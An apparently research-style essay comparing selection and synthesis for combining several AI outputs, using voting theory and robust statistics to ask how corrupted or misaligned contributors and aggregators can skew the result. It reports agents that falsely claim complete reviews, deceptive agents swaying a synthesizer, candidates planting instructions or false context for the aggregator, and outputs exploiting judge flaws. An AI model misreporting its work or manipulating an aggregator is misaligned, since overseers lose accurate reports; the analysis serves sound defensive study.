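# Selecting or synthesizing an answer from multiple AI outputs: manipulation and honesty

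## Two ways to turn many AI outputs into one answer

Answer aggregation is the step that turns several AI outputs for one question into a single answer. Language models generate text partly at random, so one model gives different answers on different runs, and answers from different models vary even more. Developers use this variation by generating several outputs, comparing them and returning one result. Commercial services do this too. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, released Fusion in June 2026. It sends a prompt to a panel of models and has a judge model write the final answer from their responses.

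An overseer, meaning the person or program that relies on the result, can either select one of the AI outputs unchanged or have a new answer written from several of them. The choice between these methods mostly affects quality when every output is an honest attempt, but it becomes a security question when an adversary, a fault or a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developers') has determined the content of some outputs.

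A candidate, or sample, is one complete output, and the pool is the set of candidates for one question. A contributor is the model, agent or document that a candidate comes from. The aggregator is the rule or model that turns the pool into the final answer. A sample is corrupted if an adversary, a fault or a misaligned model set its content. All other samples are called honest, even if they are wrong.

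### Why an overseer draws several outputs

Part of the reason is noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge which of two fixed answers was better on 500 prompts, twice with an identical setup. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. Among prompts that an earlier run had scored as exact ties, 43.4% changed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a smaller effect for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over ten identical runs on 50 prompts, the mean flip rate was 6.4%, and ten prompts received different verdicts across runs. Both experiments ran at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness from a model's output.

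Noise in AI outputs is harder to tolerate because agents often misreport their own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and checked each agent's final report against the log of what it had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had not opened every file. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. Nobody had pressed the agents to lie, and the measure doesn't depend on any theory of their motives because it compares their reports with their own logs.

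Taking more samples helps with mistakes that differ from one sample to the next, but does little about a mistake that all the samples share. For this reason, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as a component of reliability separate from accuracy.

### Selection and synthesis

Test-time scaling means using more computation when a model answers, rather than when it is trained. In the general setup described in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), one or more models produce a set of samples, and an aggregation function turns them into a final response. Success depends on coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, and on aggregation quality, which determines whether a correct sample leads to a correct final response. The survey divides aggregation methods into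 selection, which picks one sample by some criterion, and fusion, which merges several samples by weighting them or generating new text.

The survey's line between selection and fusion is a little blurry. Weighted best-of-N, for example, adds up a verifier's scores for each distinct answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The survey classifies this as fusion, even though the result is an answer that some candidate already gave. A clearer distinction depends only on the output. Selection returns one candidate unchanged, while synthesis produces a new answer from several candidates, so weighted best-of-N counts as selection.

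Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-BLENDER*, write the condition for selection as $\hat{y} \in Y$, where $Y$ is the pool. Khairi, D’souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, write synthesis as $y^* = F(x, Y)$ with $y^* \notin Y$, where $x$ is the question and $F$ is a language model that reads the pool and writes the answer. They call $F$ the fusor, though synthesizer is a plainer name. They note that the fusor can still copy one candidate whole, so $y^* \notin Y$ usually holds but is not guaranteed.

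As Jiang and colleagues point out, selection is limited to the pool of candidates, so its result is never better than the best one. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) calls selection an all-or-nothing commitment because it discards the good parts of the other candidates and keeps the bad parts of the winner. But the same limit also protects an overseer who worries about manipulation, because a selected answer contains only statements that a contributor made.

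### The basic rules

Majority vote is the simplest rule. If $a_i$ is the final answer of candidate $i$ among $N$ candidates, the rule returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a],$$

the answer that occurs most often. (Strictly this is a plurality when no answer has over half.) Researchers call it self-consistency when all the candidates come from one model. It needs answers that can match exactly, such as a number or a verdict.

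For longer texts, which almost never match exactly, one can pick the candidate closest to all the others. This is the medoid. With a similarity function $U$,

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \in Y} U(y, y').$$

Machine translation researchers arrived at the same formula under the name minimum Bayes risk decoding, which means choosing the output with the lowest expected error. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) state explicitly in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* that this output is the medoid. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) show in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that majority vote is the special case where $U$ is 1 when two final answers agree and 0 otherwise. They also warn that the rule overlooks the same errors as its similarity measure. For example, the translation metric COMET is insensitive to names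 and numbers, and choosing outputs by it produced more errors in both.

Best-of-N ignores agreement. A judge or a reward model (a model trained to predict how highly people would rate a text) gives each candidate a score $R$, and the rule returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} R(x, y).$$

A larger pool of outputs gives a better winner if the judge is good. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a larger pool also makes it easier to find an output that exploits any flaw in the judge.

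A claim-by-claim vote first splits the candidate answers into separate claims. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, distinguish global plurality, which returns the complete set of judgments that most members submitted, from issuewise plurality, which settles each issue separately. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, apply the issuewise idea to prose. They split 50 samples into sentences, group those with the same meaning, drop every group whose count falls below a threshold $\Theta$, and have a language model combine one sentence from each remaining group into an answer. A majority rule would set $\Theta$ above half the number of samples. On two of their four test sets, they instead chose $\Theta$ so that the remaining groups fit comfortably in the model's context window (the amount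 of text it can read at once), which can let through a statement that only a minority of samples made.

Finally, a synthesizer model has no formula beyond $F(x, Y)$, and its behavior depends on the model and its instructions. For example, the strict prompt in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) tells the model to use only information in the candidates, and to omit a disputed claim or mark it as uncertain when the candidates don't resolve the dispute. Nothing enforces these instructions if the model doesn't follow them.

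Many real systems combine rules, and their last step determines whether they count as selection or synthesis. Jiang and colleagues rank the outputs of eleven models by pairwise comparison and pass the top three to a model that fuses them, so their system is synthesis with selection as a filter. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar process, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, a verification step filters out false positives, and the result is one overview comment plus notes on specific lines. Jinnai and colleagues use only selection. They add the judge's score to $\beta$ times the average similarity and return the answer with the highest total. This rule is best-of-N at $\beta = 0$ and the medoid as $\beta$ grows without limit. *Majority of the Bests* also uses only selection, resampling the pool to estimate which answer best-of-N would return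 most often. The four-step method of Thirukovalluru and colleagues counts as synthesis because a language model writes its final text, so that text can contain a distorted sentence even after a careful vote.

### Five reports on one code change

Suppose five agents review a change to a login system. Three are honest and two are corrupted. All three defects in the table are real, and the statement about the tests is false.

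| Report | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | unsafe | expired login tokens still work |
| 2 (honest) | unsafe | passwords end up in a log file |
| 3 (honest) | unsafe | a failed permission check lets the request through |
| 4 (corrupted) | safe | tests cover every changed line |
| 5 (corrupted) | safe | tests cover every changed line |

Majority vote returns "unsafe" by three to two. The result would flip if one more report were corrupted or one honest reviewer made a mistake. Inconsistent wording could also flip it, and this is harder to notice. If the honest agents had written "unsafe", "needs changes" and "do not merge", and nobody had mapped these to a common label, "safe" would win with two votes against one for each of the others.

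The medoid depends on the distance measure. If distance is 0 for matching verdicts and 1 for different ones, each honest report has a total distance of 2 and each corrupted report 3, so an honest report wins. Comparing whole texts can reverse this result. For example, if any two honest reports are 0.5 apart because they describe different defects, an honest and a corrupted report are 0.6 apart, and the two corrupted reports (4 and 5) are copies at distance 0, then each honest report totals 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 and each corrupted one 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The rule then selects a corrupted report even though most reports are honest. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general, because copies are closer to each other than honest reports that describe different defects.

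Best-of-N returns whichever report the judge likes best. A judge that can verify the defects will pick an honest report even if four of the five are corrupted. But if the judge rewards confidence and polish, a single corrupted report with a well-written "safe" verdict is enough to make the final answer wrong.

In a claim-by-claim vote, "unsafe" gets three votes but each defect gets only one, so a strict majority rule returns a verdict with no reason attached. Lowering the threshold to two makes the result worse, because the false statement about the tests and the verdict "safe" now pass alongside "unsafe", while all three true findings still drop out. They drop out because an agent's silence about a defect counts as a vote against it. A second round that asked all five agents about each defect would probably fix this, but it would require more calls and rely on the corrupted agents again.

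Only the synthesizer can say that the change is unsafe for three separate reasons, which is the answer an overseer would most want. It can also return "broadly safe, with three minor points to address", a verdict that none of the five agents reached. A persuasive falsehood could lead it to this verdict, and so could a line in report 4 claiming that the other reviewers had read an outdated version of the code.

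### The threats

The example already contains most of the ways in which aggregation goes wrong under attack. They come down to five.

- One corrupted sample. It can win best-of-N if it fools the judge, or sway a synthesizer, but it changes a vote only when the honest samples are already close to evenly split.
- A coordinated minority. Several corrupted samples, fewer than half, repeat the same thing. Rules that count or measure closeness reward repetition, and honest samples rarely repeat one another word for word.
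- A corrupted majority. Every rule that relies on agreement now works for the adversary, and only an aggregator with its own means of checking can recover. Honest samples that share one mistake have the same effect on a vote without any adversary at all.
- Text aimed at the aggregator itself. A candidate can contain instructions or false context for the model that reads it. A program that counts extracted labels offers little to aim at, while judges and synthesizers have to read the text.
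- A corrupted aggregator. The judge or synthesizer is itself faulty or misaligned.

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) covers cases in which one to three deceptive agents feed a synthesizing model. More deceptive agents did more harm. How far a minority can in principle shift the answer under each rule is a separate, mathematical question.

Selection and synthesis differ most when the aggregator is corrupted. A corrupted selector can choose badly, but only from the pool, and a simple text comparison can confirm that its output came from there. If the selection rule is a plain count, anyone can repeat the count. A corrupted synthesizer, by contrast, can write anything. This threat is not always independent of the others. In one experiment, Khairi and colleagues used the same model, Cohere's Command A, to write the candidates and fuse them. If a model in that position were misaligned,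 both the pool and the aggregator would be corrupted.

### What an honest answer means

People who ask for an "honest" final answer may want it to be true, faithful to the pool of candidates, or traceable. A faithful answer asserts only what the candidates support and doesn't hide where they disagree. A traceable answer lets an overseer follow each statement back to its source.

An answer can easily have one of these properties without the others. If three of the five reviewers had been corrupted, "three of five reviewers consider the change safe" would be a faithful summary that leaves the overseer with a false belief about the code. If a synthesizer noticed a fourth defect by itself and added it, the addition would be true but would not be a report of what the pool said. Selection does well on traceability, since the whole text has one source, but less well on faithfulness than one might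 expect. An overseer who receives only report 1 doesn't learn about the other two defects or that two reviewers dissented. The strict prompt quoted earlier has a similar gap, because a synthesizer that omits a disputed claim asserts nothing unsupported but also leaves out the dispute.

Answers are hardest to trace to their sources when they are synthesized, sometimes by design. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) notes that a synthesized output can differ from every input, so there may be no single candidate to compare it with. The fusion prompts in *Thomson* (2026) instruct the model to answer the task directly, without referring to the candidates, because remarks about combining responses otherwise leak into the text. This makes the answer cleaner but removes any sign that it came from several, possibly conflicting, sources. Model Council, a feature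 of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, instead keeps each model's full report and adds a summary of where the models agree, where they diverge and what each one contributes, so readers can check the summary against the reports.

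## Theory: choosing a whole answer or voting on each claim

Some claims in a long answer constrain others. A reviewer who writes that expired login tokens still work, and that any such flaw makes a code change unsafe, has to conclude that the change is unsafe. Selecting one contributor's whole answer preserves these logical links, but voting on each claim separately can break them, even when every contributor reasoned correctly.

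Judgment aggregation, a branch of the mathematical study of voting, deals with this problem. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, describes it as finding collective answers to a set of yes/no questions when some answers limit others. The theory grew out of court verdicts and committee decisions, but Christian List calls the results significant for AI systems in which several agents aggregate information (*How groups make good decisions*, a statement from LMU Munich).

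### How consistent answers produce an inconsistent result

Dietrich and List imagine three experts judging whether the concentration of greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level in 2050 (p), whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free that year (q), and whether q would follow from p.

| Claim | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
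| if p then q | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| q | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Each expert's views are consistent. Expert 2, for example, expects the high concentration but denies that it would melt the ice. The majority views are inconsistent, because most experts accept p, most accept that p leads to q, and most reject q. A synthesizer that accurately reported the majority view on each claim would therefore write an answer that contradicts itself.

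The same problem arises with numerical estimates. In another example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker (x), its number of workers (y) and its GDP (z), and all agree that z = x × y.

| | Productivity x (euros) | Workers y | GDP z (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
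| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

The median productivity times the median number of workers is 2,756 billion, but the median GDP is 2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent. Average productivity times the average number of workers is 3,090 billion, but the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

### Six conditions that no rule can meet together

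Dietrich and List ask whether a better rule could avoid this. They set out six conditions that one might expect of it:

- It works for every combination of consistent answers (universality).
- Its result is always consistent (collective rationality).
- It treats all contributors alike (anonymity).
- It doesn't favor one answer over another. If a group of contributors can carry answer A against everyone else's B, the same group could carry B against A (pairwise neutrality).
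- Its result on each claim depends only on what the contributors said about that claim (issuewise independence).
- Its result stays the same when one more contributor switches to it (reinforcement monotonicity).

They prove in Theorem 1 that no rule meets all six conditions if the problem contains three or more claims that cannot all be true together, although any smaller group of them could be. The claims p, "if p then q" and "not q" form such a set, as do three figures that violate z = x × y. Ten unrelated facts contain no such set, and an odd number of contributors can settle them by majority vote without breaking any condition.

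Dictatorship, global plurality and distance-based rules are the only usual rules that are always consistent. A dictatorship returns the same contributor's answer every time, so it fails anonymity. Global plurality, which picks the most common complete answer, and distance-based rules fail issuewise independence. A distance-based rule picks the consistent answer with the smallest total distance to the pool, even if nobody gave that answer, whereas the medoid must be an answer from the pool. Distance-based rules are therefore a form of synthesis that can't produce a self-contradictory answer.

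Even consistent rules can disagree with one another. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, use an example with 17 voters:

| | p and r | p and s | q | p and q | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 voters | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 voters | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 7 voters | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

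The majority accepts q and "p and r", which together imply "p and q", but it rejects "p and q". Global plurality would return the answer of the seven voters, while the distance-based rule returns the answer of the six. The ranked agenda rule goes through the claims from most to least supported and skips any that would contradict those it has already accepted. It returns no, no, yes, no, yes, a combination that none of the 17 voters gave. An overseer who asks only for a consistent synthesis could therefore get any of these three answers.

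### Why the median resists strategic misreporting

Dietrich and List also study contributors who misreport their views to influence the result. By their definition, a contributor can manipulate the result on a claim if the result would differ from the contributor's view after an honest report, but some false report would move it toward that view.

Averaging fails this test. In the GDP example, the average estimate of the number of workers is 30 million, and Expert 2 believes the number is 39 million. By reporting 66 million, Expert 2 could raise the average to exactly 39 million. The median stays at 26 million however high Expert 2's report is, and a report below 26 million could only lower it, further from what Expert 2 believes. A majority vote on a yes/no claim also gives voters no reason to misreport, because voting against your own view never helps it win.

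Theorem 2 shows that any non-manipulable rule that accepts all consistent inputs must satisfy both issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Without independence, a contributor can sometimes change the result on one claim by misreporting another, and without monotonicity, they can sometimes change it by misreporting the claim itself. Theorem 3 follows from the first two theorems and shows that, for problems with three-way clashes, no non-manipulable rule satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. Taking a median or majority on each claim resists misreporting but can produce a contradictory answer, while global plurality and distance-based rules always produce consistent answers but can be manipulated. Dictatorship avoids both problems only by ignoring all but one contributor.

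One way around the theorem is to vote only on some claims, the premises, and derive the rest. With productivity and the number of workers as premises, the GDP estimate becomes 2,756 billion and the three figures are consistent. However, the result depends on the choice of premises. If the number of workers and GDP were the premises, productivity would be about 111,500 euros instead of 106,000.

This method also gives contributors a reason to lie about premises. In an earlier paper, *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List describe a committee that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, another thinks the candidate is good only at teaching, and the third thinks the candidate is good only at research. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the candidate gets tenure even though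 two of the three members oppose it. The third member can block tenure by falsely voting against the candidate's research. Similarly, an agent in a code review could change the verdict by lying about one finding.

Another way out is to leave some claims undecided. Suppose a rule accepts a claim only if at least $m$ of $n$ contributors support it. The 2007 paper gives the condition for guaranteed consistency as

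$$m > n - \frac{n}{z},$$

where $z$ is the size of the largest set of claims that clash only when all of them are present. For five contributors and a three-way clash, $m$ must be more than 3.33, so each claim needs four votes. Counting shows why. Three clashing claims with four votes each would need twelve votes, but a consistent contributor can support at most two of the three, which makes ten votes at most. This rule is also non-manipulable, but it returns nothing on a claim that splits the contributors three to two.

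The conflict disappears if one contributor is in the middle on every variable. Taking the median of each variable then gives that contributor's whole answer, so synthesis and selection produce the same result.

### How an adversary differs from a strategic expert

The manipulator in these theorems is an expert who wants the group to share their sincere opinion. The 2007 paper notes that people can also want a group to say something they don't believe. For example, the owner of an oil company might accept that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but want a committee to deny it, because the tax on emissions depends on the committee's finding. The adversary behind a corrupted sample is more like the oil company owner than the sincere expert, and may be satisfied with any false output.

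A rule can therefore be non-manipulable but easy to attack. One example is a rule that returns the highest estimate in the pool. No sincere expert can gain by misreporting, because an expert who finds the result too high cannot lower it, and the expert with the highest estimate already agrees with it. But a single corrupted sample can raise the result without limit. A rule's breakdown point, the share of corrupted samples it can tolerate, is a separate property from non-manipulability.

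The theory still helps against an adversary by making the worst case easy to calculate under some rules. If a rule decides each yes/no claim separately, and extra support never hurts a claim, then an adversary who wants a falsehood accepted can do no better than assert it in every corrupted sample. Under global plurality or a distance-based rule, the adversary might instead attack through another claim that looks harmless.

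Coordination weakens the guarantee even when all voters want the result to match their own views on as many claims as possible. Under this assumption, Botan, Novaro and Endriss (2016) show in *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation* that voting on each claim with a fixed threshold resists manipulation by one voter, or by two working together, but that groups of three or more can manipulate essentially all attractive rules. Botan (2019), in *Strategic Behavior in JA*, gives an example with five voters and three claims. Three voters each accept a different pair of claims and the other two reject everything, so each claim loses by three votes to two. If the first three all accept every claim, all the claims pass, and each of the three agrees with the result on two claims instead of one.

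Botan and colleagues recover the protection by assuming that manipulators fear their partners will back out. This assumption doesn't help against corrupted samples when one adversary writes all of them. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* treats bribery, the literature's term for an outsider influencing other people's votes, as a separate problem.

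### Returning the most representative answer

Endriss and Grandi (2014) favor selection in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*. Their rules pick one voter and return that voter's ballot, a list of yes/no judgments. If every ballot obeys some constraint, so does the result. Endriss and Grandi note that no other kind of rule guarantees this for every possible constraint.

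The difficulty is choosing which voter's ballot to return. The average-voter rule returns the medoid, the ballot with the smallest total distance to the others, where distance is the number of claims on which two ballots differ (the Hamming distance). The majority-voter rule is quicker to compute and returns the ballot closest to the claim-by-claim majority.

Choosing one voter's whole ballot can produce almost as few disagreements as voting on each project separately. In one of their examples, 41 voters judge three projects. Twenty accept only projects 2 and 3, ten accept only 1 and 3, and eleven accept only 1 and 2. The majority accepts all three projects, which differs from each voter's ballot on one project, for a total of 41 disagreements. The average-voter rule returns the ballot of the twenty, with 42 disagreements. If the budget covers only two projects, the majority result is impossible,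 and the ballot of the twenty has the fewest disagreements of the remaining options.

Endriss and Grandi prove that the total distance under either rule is always less than twice that of the best consistent answer (unless that distance is zero). No selection rule can guarantee a factor smaller than two. To see this, suppose $n$ voters judge $n$ claims, and each voter accepts only one claim, different from everyone else's. Rejecting every claim gives $n$ disagreements in total, while selecting any voter's ballot gives $2(n-1)$. The ratio is $2(n-1)/n$, which is 1.6 for five voters and approaches 2 as $n$ grows.

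The bound measures how close an answer is to the pool, not whether it is true. In the earlier code review, each honest agent found a different real defect, and the closest answer would leave out all three.

With $n$ voters, a rule that always returns the same voter's ballot can be $n-1$ times as far from the pool as the best answer. *Voting as Selection of the Most Representative Voter* (Endriss, 2014) shows that global plurality can do almost as badly, because two identical ballots can beat many that differ only slightly. For example, suppose three of five ballots each accept nine of ten claims, with the first rejecting only claim 1, the second only claim 2 and the third only claim 3. The other two ballots are identical, accepting claims 1 to 3 and rejecting the other seven. Global plurality returns the identical ballot, which overturns the majority on seven claims.

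### Five answers with ten claims each

To compare these rules when truth is the goal, suppose five candidates answer the same ten yes/no questions. Each of the 50 claims is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The claims have no logical links, so voting on each one can't produce a contradiction.

One candidate is right on all ten claims with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. A perfect selector, which always recognizes a fully right answer, succeeds if the pool contains at least one:

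$$1 - (1 - 0.9^{10})^5 \approx 0.88.$$

The claim-by-claim vote gets a claim wrong only if at least three of the five candidates do. This has probability

$$q = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{5-k} \approx 0.0086,$$

so the vote is right on all ten claims with probability $(1-q)^{10} \approx 0.92$. It beats even perfect selection because it can build a fully right answer from five candidates that each contain a mistake. (Synthesized answers sometimes beat the best candidate in practice too.)

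Real selectors need a judge or a measure of agreement. The medoid, the candidate that agrees most with the others, does well here without a judge. If the vote is right on every claim and the pool contains a fully right candidate, the medoid is fully right, because each error makes a candidate disagree with most of the others on that claim. Both conditions hold with probability 0.83, so the medoid's chance of being fully right is between 0.83 and 0.88.

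Global plurality does much worse. The probability that at least two candidates are fully right, and so agree exactly, is only 0.57. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that with $K$ equally likely answers, two voters agree with probability of only about $1/K$, plus a small term for shared context. That estimate is too low for competent contributors, whose answers cluster around the truth. Ten yes/no claims allow 1,024 different answers, but two candidates in the example match exactly about 14% of the time. This is still rare enough that global plurality has few matching answers to count.

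Now suppose some of the five samples are corrupted. The corrupted samples all assert the same chosen falsehood on one question but answer the other nine like honest samples.

| Corrupted samples | Vote accepts the chosen falsehood | Vote right on all ten claims | Perfect selector finds a fully right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
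| 3 | 100% | 0 | 0.58 |

With two corrupted samples, the falsehood wins the vote if just one honest sample also gets the chosen claim wrong, and voting no longer does better than perfect selection. But selection would do worse in practice than this comparison suggests, because no real judge is perfect and an adversary would write the corrupted samples to appeal to the judge.

Requiring four votes out of five protects better against false statements. With two corrupted samples, a false statement then passes only if at least two of the three honest samples also get it wrong, which lowers the chance from 27.1% to 2.8%. But the two corrupted samples can now always block the true statement, since only three honest votes remain. Even without an attack, the stricter rule leaves an average of 0.8 of the ten claims undecided. It may still be the better rule for an overseer who can follow up on missing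 claims.

### When the errors are not independent

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent both within each answer and between answers, and these assumptions fail in different ways. If mistakes cluster within an answer, selection improves relative to voting. In the extreme case, a candidate gets all ten claims right with probability 0.9 and all ten wrong otherwise. The vote then succeeds with probability 0.991 and a perfect selector with probability 0.99999.

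Both methods do worse when candidates share mistakes. Suppose each candidate still has a 10% error rate, but on each claim there is a 5% chance that all five make the same mistake, and the remaining mistakes are independent. The probability of success falls from 0.92 to 0.59 for the vote and from 0.88 to 0.59 for the perfect selector, because neither method can recover a correct claim that no candidate made.

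Dietrich and List's remaining theorems describe this limit. Theorem 4 assumes that contributors err independently and that each has less than a 50% chance of overestimating any value and less than a 50% chance of underestimating it. As the group grows, the median on each issue becomes almost certain to be correct, and contradictions disappear because the truth is consistent. Theorem 5 allows for shared influences that sometimes mislead everyone. Larger groups still do better, but their reliability typically has a ceiling below certainty.

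For language models that ceiling can be low. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences. On 1,000 items, all nine were wrong 51 times, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was $\bar{\phi} = 0.39$ (it is 0.47 in the shared-mistake example above). Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes for $k$ judges,

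$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

which gives about 2.2 for the nine models and about 2 for any five of them. The majority was right on 72% of items, when independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, and the annotators were divided on many items. On a different task with two possible answers, where the models were more accurate, the shortfall was 7.6 percentage points instead of 22, but the effective number of votes was still only about 2.5. Five runs of a single model would probably share even more mistakes than models from different developers do.

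*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls this pattern "confabulation consensus", in which many agents reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning. It proposes merging duplicate lines of reasoning and checking the points where the remaining ones diverge, instead of counting votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the vote but uses information about how the models' answers relate to one another, and reports consistent gains over standard methods. Kohli's results suggest that such gains are limited, because the established weighting methods in that study closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when given the correct answers.

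## Theory: how far a corrupted minority can move the result

A rule that gives sincere experts no reason to misreport can still fail when an adversary writes some of the samples. Its robustness then depends on how many samples the adversary needs and how far those samples can move the result.

### Breakdown points

Robust statistics, the study of estimates from partly corrupted data, measures the first of these with the breakdown point. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) defines it as the smallest share of corrupted inputs that lets an adversary push a result arbitrarily far from its honest value.

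Suppose four honest agents estimate that a bug affects 100, 110, 120 and 130 user accounts, and a fifth, corrupted agent answers one million. The mean is about 200,000, and a larger lie would raise it further. The median is 120. If a second agent were corrupted, the median would still lie between the lowest and highest honest estimates, but an adversary who corrupted three of the five could set it to anything. Corrupting fewer agents can still cause smaller errors. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that, for normally distributed data, every rule suffers some error in proportion to the corrupted share, and that the median does about as well as any rule can.

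The geometric median extends the median to answers with several dimensions. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. It is usually not one of the inputs, so unlike the medoid it counts as synthesis.

| Rule | Corrupted samples needed out of five | Share of a pool of n |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1/n |
| Median | 3 | about 1/2 |
| Geometric median | 3 | about 1/2 |
| Medoid | 3 | about 1/2 |
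| Best-of-N with a judge that can be fooled | 1 | 1/n |

A rule that ignores its inputs is useless, even though it never breaks down. Among rules that shift with the data, so that adding ten to every input adds ten to the result, the highest possible breakdown point is one half.

Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025), in *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces*, extend the result beyond numbers. They prove that choosing the object with the smallest total distance to the inputs has a breakdown point of at least one half for any metric, meaning a distance under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The proof covers rankings, graphs, and text strings compared by edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another).

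The condition on distance matters in practice. Minimizing squared distances gives the mean, which one input can move arbitrarily far. Squaring also makes the medoid easier to corrupt. If three honest answers are at 0 on a line and an adversary places two at M and 2M, the squared distances from M sum to 4M² and those from 0 to 5M², so the medoid is the corrupted answer at M, however large M is. Cosine distance, a common way to compare texts that a model has turned into vectors, behaves like a squared distance here, but its square root is a metric.

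Weights can also undo the protection. Nienkötter and colleagues give the example of three numbers with weights 1, 1 and 3. The third outweighs the other two combined, so corrupting it alone can move the weighted median anywhere. An overseer who gives one trusted model more than half the total weight has the same problem.

The breakdown point is not very useful for a vote between fixed options, because no answer is arbitrarily far from another. The number of corrupted samples needed to change the result depends on the margin among the honest samples, as in the code review example. A synthesizer model has no formula from which to derive a breakdown point, so only attack experiments can show how many corrupted samples it tolerates.

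### One high score defeats best-of-N

Best-of-N returns a single corrupted candidate if the judge scores it above every honest one, no matter how many honest candidates there are. Adding honest candidates helps only by raising the highest honest score, so it doesn't help if a flaw in the judge lets the corrupted candidate score higher than any honest answer can.

A larger pool can even help the adversary. Suppose 20% of the samples are corrupted, and each corrupted sample has an independent 5% chance of fooling the judge into giving it a top score. In a pool of five, the one corrupted sample succeeds 5% of the time. In a pool of 100, the adversary gets 20 attempts and needs only one to succeed, which happens with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$.

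### How far a corrupted medoid can be from the honest answers

The medoid's breakdown point shows that a corrupted minority can't move the medoid arbitrarily far, but it doesn't show how far the minority can move it. The triangle inequality gives a bound on that distance. Suppose there are $h$ honest answers, any two of which are at most $D$ apart, and $f$ corrupted answers, with $f < h$. Suppose also that the medoid is a corrupted answer $c$. Let $x$ be any honest answer, and let $r$ be its distance from $c$.

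Each of the other $h-1$ honest answers is at least $r - D$ from $c$, so the honest answers contribute at least $r + (h-1)(r-D) = hr - (h-1)D$ to the total distance of $c$. They contribute at most $(h-1)D$ to the total of $x$. Each corrupted answer can be at most $r$ farther from $x$ than from $c$, which adds at most $fr$ to the disadvantage of $x$. Since $c$ has the smallest total,

$$hr - (h-1)D \le (h-1)D + fr, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \le \frac{2(h-1)D}{h-f}.$$

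A corrupted medoid therefore lies within $2D$ of every honest answer if one of five samples is corrupted, and within $4D$ if two are. With 49 corrupted samples out of 100, the bound is $50D$.

The geometric median has a bound of nearly the same form. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026), which deals with training a model when some machines send corrupted updates, proves that its distance from the honest average is at most

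$$2\left(1 + \frac{B}{n-2B}\right)$$

times the average distance of the honest inputs from that same average, where $B$ of the $n$ inputs are corrupted. In the notation above, this factor is $2h/(h-f)$.

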